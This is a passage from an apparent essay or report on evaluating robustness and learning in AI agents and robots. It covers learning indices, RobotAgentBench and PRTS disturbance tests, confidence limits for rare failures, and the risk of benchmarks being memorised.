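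Two further indices cover learning. For the *durable learning index*, the tester teaches the system new facts or procedures and retests it after one, three and seven days, in fresh sessions without tools. The index is the average share of its original score that the system keeps. The *error-decay index* is the proportional fall in the error rate when the system retries tasks it first got wrong, this time with feedback. The index is reduced if some attempts made things worse. A system that goes from 80% errors to 20% without a setback scores (0.8 − 0.2) ÷ 0.8 = 0.75. In the terms used for robots that right a fallen cup, the error-decay index measures resilience rather than robustness.

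Reynolds combines the three indices by taking the cube root of their product, so a high score on one can't fully make up for a low score on another. A system that scores 0.9, 0.9 and, for durable learning, 0.2 gets a combined score of 0.55, compared with an ordinary average of 0.67. If its durable learning score falls to 0.01, the combined score falls to 0.20. A language model whose parameters never change after training and that keeps no notes between sessions would score about this low, however well it withstood every other disturbance. Reynolds recommends always publishing the three indices beside the combined score. The values in the proposal are illustrations, not measurements.

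### Robots whose surroundings change during a task

Many robot tests introduce the disturbance before the robot starts, so the robot faces an unusual but stationary scene. *RobotAgentBench* (Mao, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs a real home in simulation and varies it to produce 50 layouts. Its robustness test is harder because it has six tasks in which people intervene or the lighting changes while the robot is working. In one task, somebody moves the coffee machine as the robot pours beans into it, so a robot that looked once and then carried out a fixed movement would pour the beans onto the counter.

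Each system attempts 30 different instances of every task and earns partial credit for progress. Partial credit gives testers more information than a pass or a fail, but it also rewards a robot that pours most of the beans and never finishes. Mao and colleagues test recovery separately, with five tasks that begin after something has gone wrong, such as a missed grasp. They also find that the robots do worse in the real home than in the simulation but rank in broadly the same order, so the simulation predicts the systems' ranking better than their success rates.

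Thirty trials leave a good deal of uncertainty about a system's success rate. If a robot succeeded in 24 of 30 pass-or-fail trials, its true success rate could plausibly be from about 63% to 91%. Another robot that succeeded in 20 of 30 might be just as good.

Practice also affects these results. In one of Mao and colleagues' setups, an AI agent writes programs to control the robot, then improves and reuses them over ten rounds of 30 instances per task. The published score comes from the last round, after the agent has had feedback from the previous nine. This score is a fair measure of a robot that will keep practising in the same home, but it doesn't measure how the robot would respond on its first day.

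Tests on physical robots tend to be smaller because people have to set up each scene. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PRTS*, tested a robot model on 14 real-world tasks with a two-armed robot and a one-armed robot, and report that it had a substantial advantage in recovering when people intervened. They had trained the model to estimate how likely the robot was to reach its instructed goal from each situation and movement. This estimate could plausibly help after somebody moves an object, because a movement that used to lead to the goal may no longer do so.

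### Rare failures and untried disturbances

Success in every trial doesn't establish that failure is impossible. After n independent trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% level of confidence:

| Trials without a failure | Failure rate that remains plausible |
|---|---|
| 30 | up to about 1 in 10 |
| 300 | up to about 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | up to about 1 in 1,000 |

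Rabanser and colleagues note that aviation regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Confirming this by flying alone would take three billion hours without a catastrophe, or more than 340,000 years for a single aircraft. Engineers in safety-critical fields therefore also analyse how each part could fail. Nuclear engineers model thousands of possible failures and estimate the probability of each, but nobody has a comparable catalogue of failures for AI agents.

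Testers can find out how an agent handles rare disturbances in far fewer trials if they create the disturbances themselves. Suppose a disturbance occurs once in 10,000 runs and an agent always fails when it does. If testers watch 3,000 ordinary runs, they have a 74% chance of never seeing it. If they create it, they see the agent fail on the first trial. However, testers can only create disturbances they have thought of, and they still need to know how often each one occurs in normal use, which is the ψ in Kitano's formula, to decide how much it matters.

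Once testers publish a list of disturbances, developers can train on it, and a better score may mean only that a system has learned those particular cases. Some Go programs, for example, learned to defend against one ring of stones and lost to the next. Reynolds suggests announcing the general types of disturbance but drawing the actual ones at random for each evaluation and publishing them only afterwards. Rabanser and colleagues want benchmarks that generate new variations instead of using a fixed set. Both methods make the test harder to memorise, but developers can still prepare for the announced types and neglect everything else.

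No measure covers disturbances that nobody has tried. Rabanser and colleagues excluded hostile attacks, and they acknowledge that their environment test omitted common events such as a new version of a program's interface. An agent with a perfect score on their three tests might still fail when an airline replaces its booking system. Testing a random sample of disturbances can help estimate robustness to the types in the sample, but a new type may have nothing in common with them.

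### Robustness scores as evidence of intelligence

The constitutive thesis concerns how well a system achieves its goals when disturbed, so the absolute success rate under disturbance is more relevant than the ratio. Agent B has the better ratio, but agent A succeeds more often under disturbance. Calculating the success rate requires weighting the goals and disturbances, and these weights come only from how many trials of each the test's designers chose to include.

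For the evidential thesis, the reason for a high score matters more than the exact score. Agents did well in the fault test partly because the surrounding software repeated failed calls for them, which is no evidence of their intelligence. The explorer in the maze is more robust than the planner because it follows a rule that suits almost any maze. That may be good evidence that whoever devised the rule is intelligent, but it is hardly evidence that the robot is.

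A low score is just as ambiguous. A robot that spills coffee beans when somebody moves the coffee machine may not have seen the movement, may have seen it but reacted too slowly, or may have learned to pour at a fixed point instead of into the machine. Only the last is a mistake about the goal. To tell these causes apart, a tester could move the machine before the robot starts pouring, and then move it more slowly during the task. A robot that succeeds in both cases has the right goal and can see the machine, so it was probably too slow in the original test.
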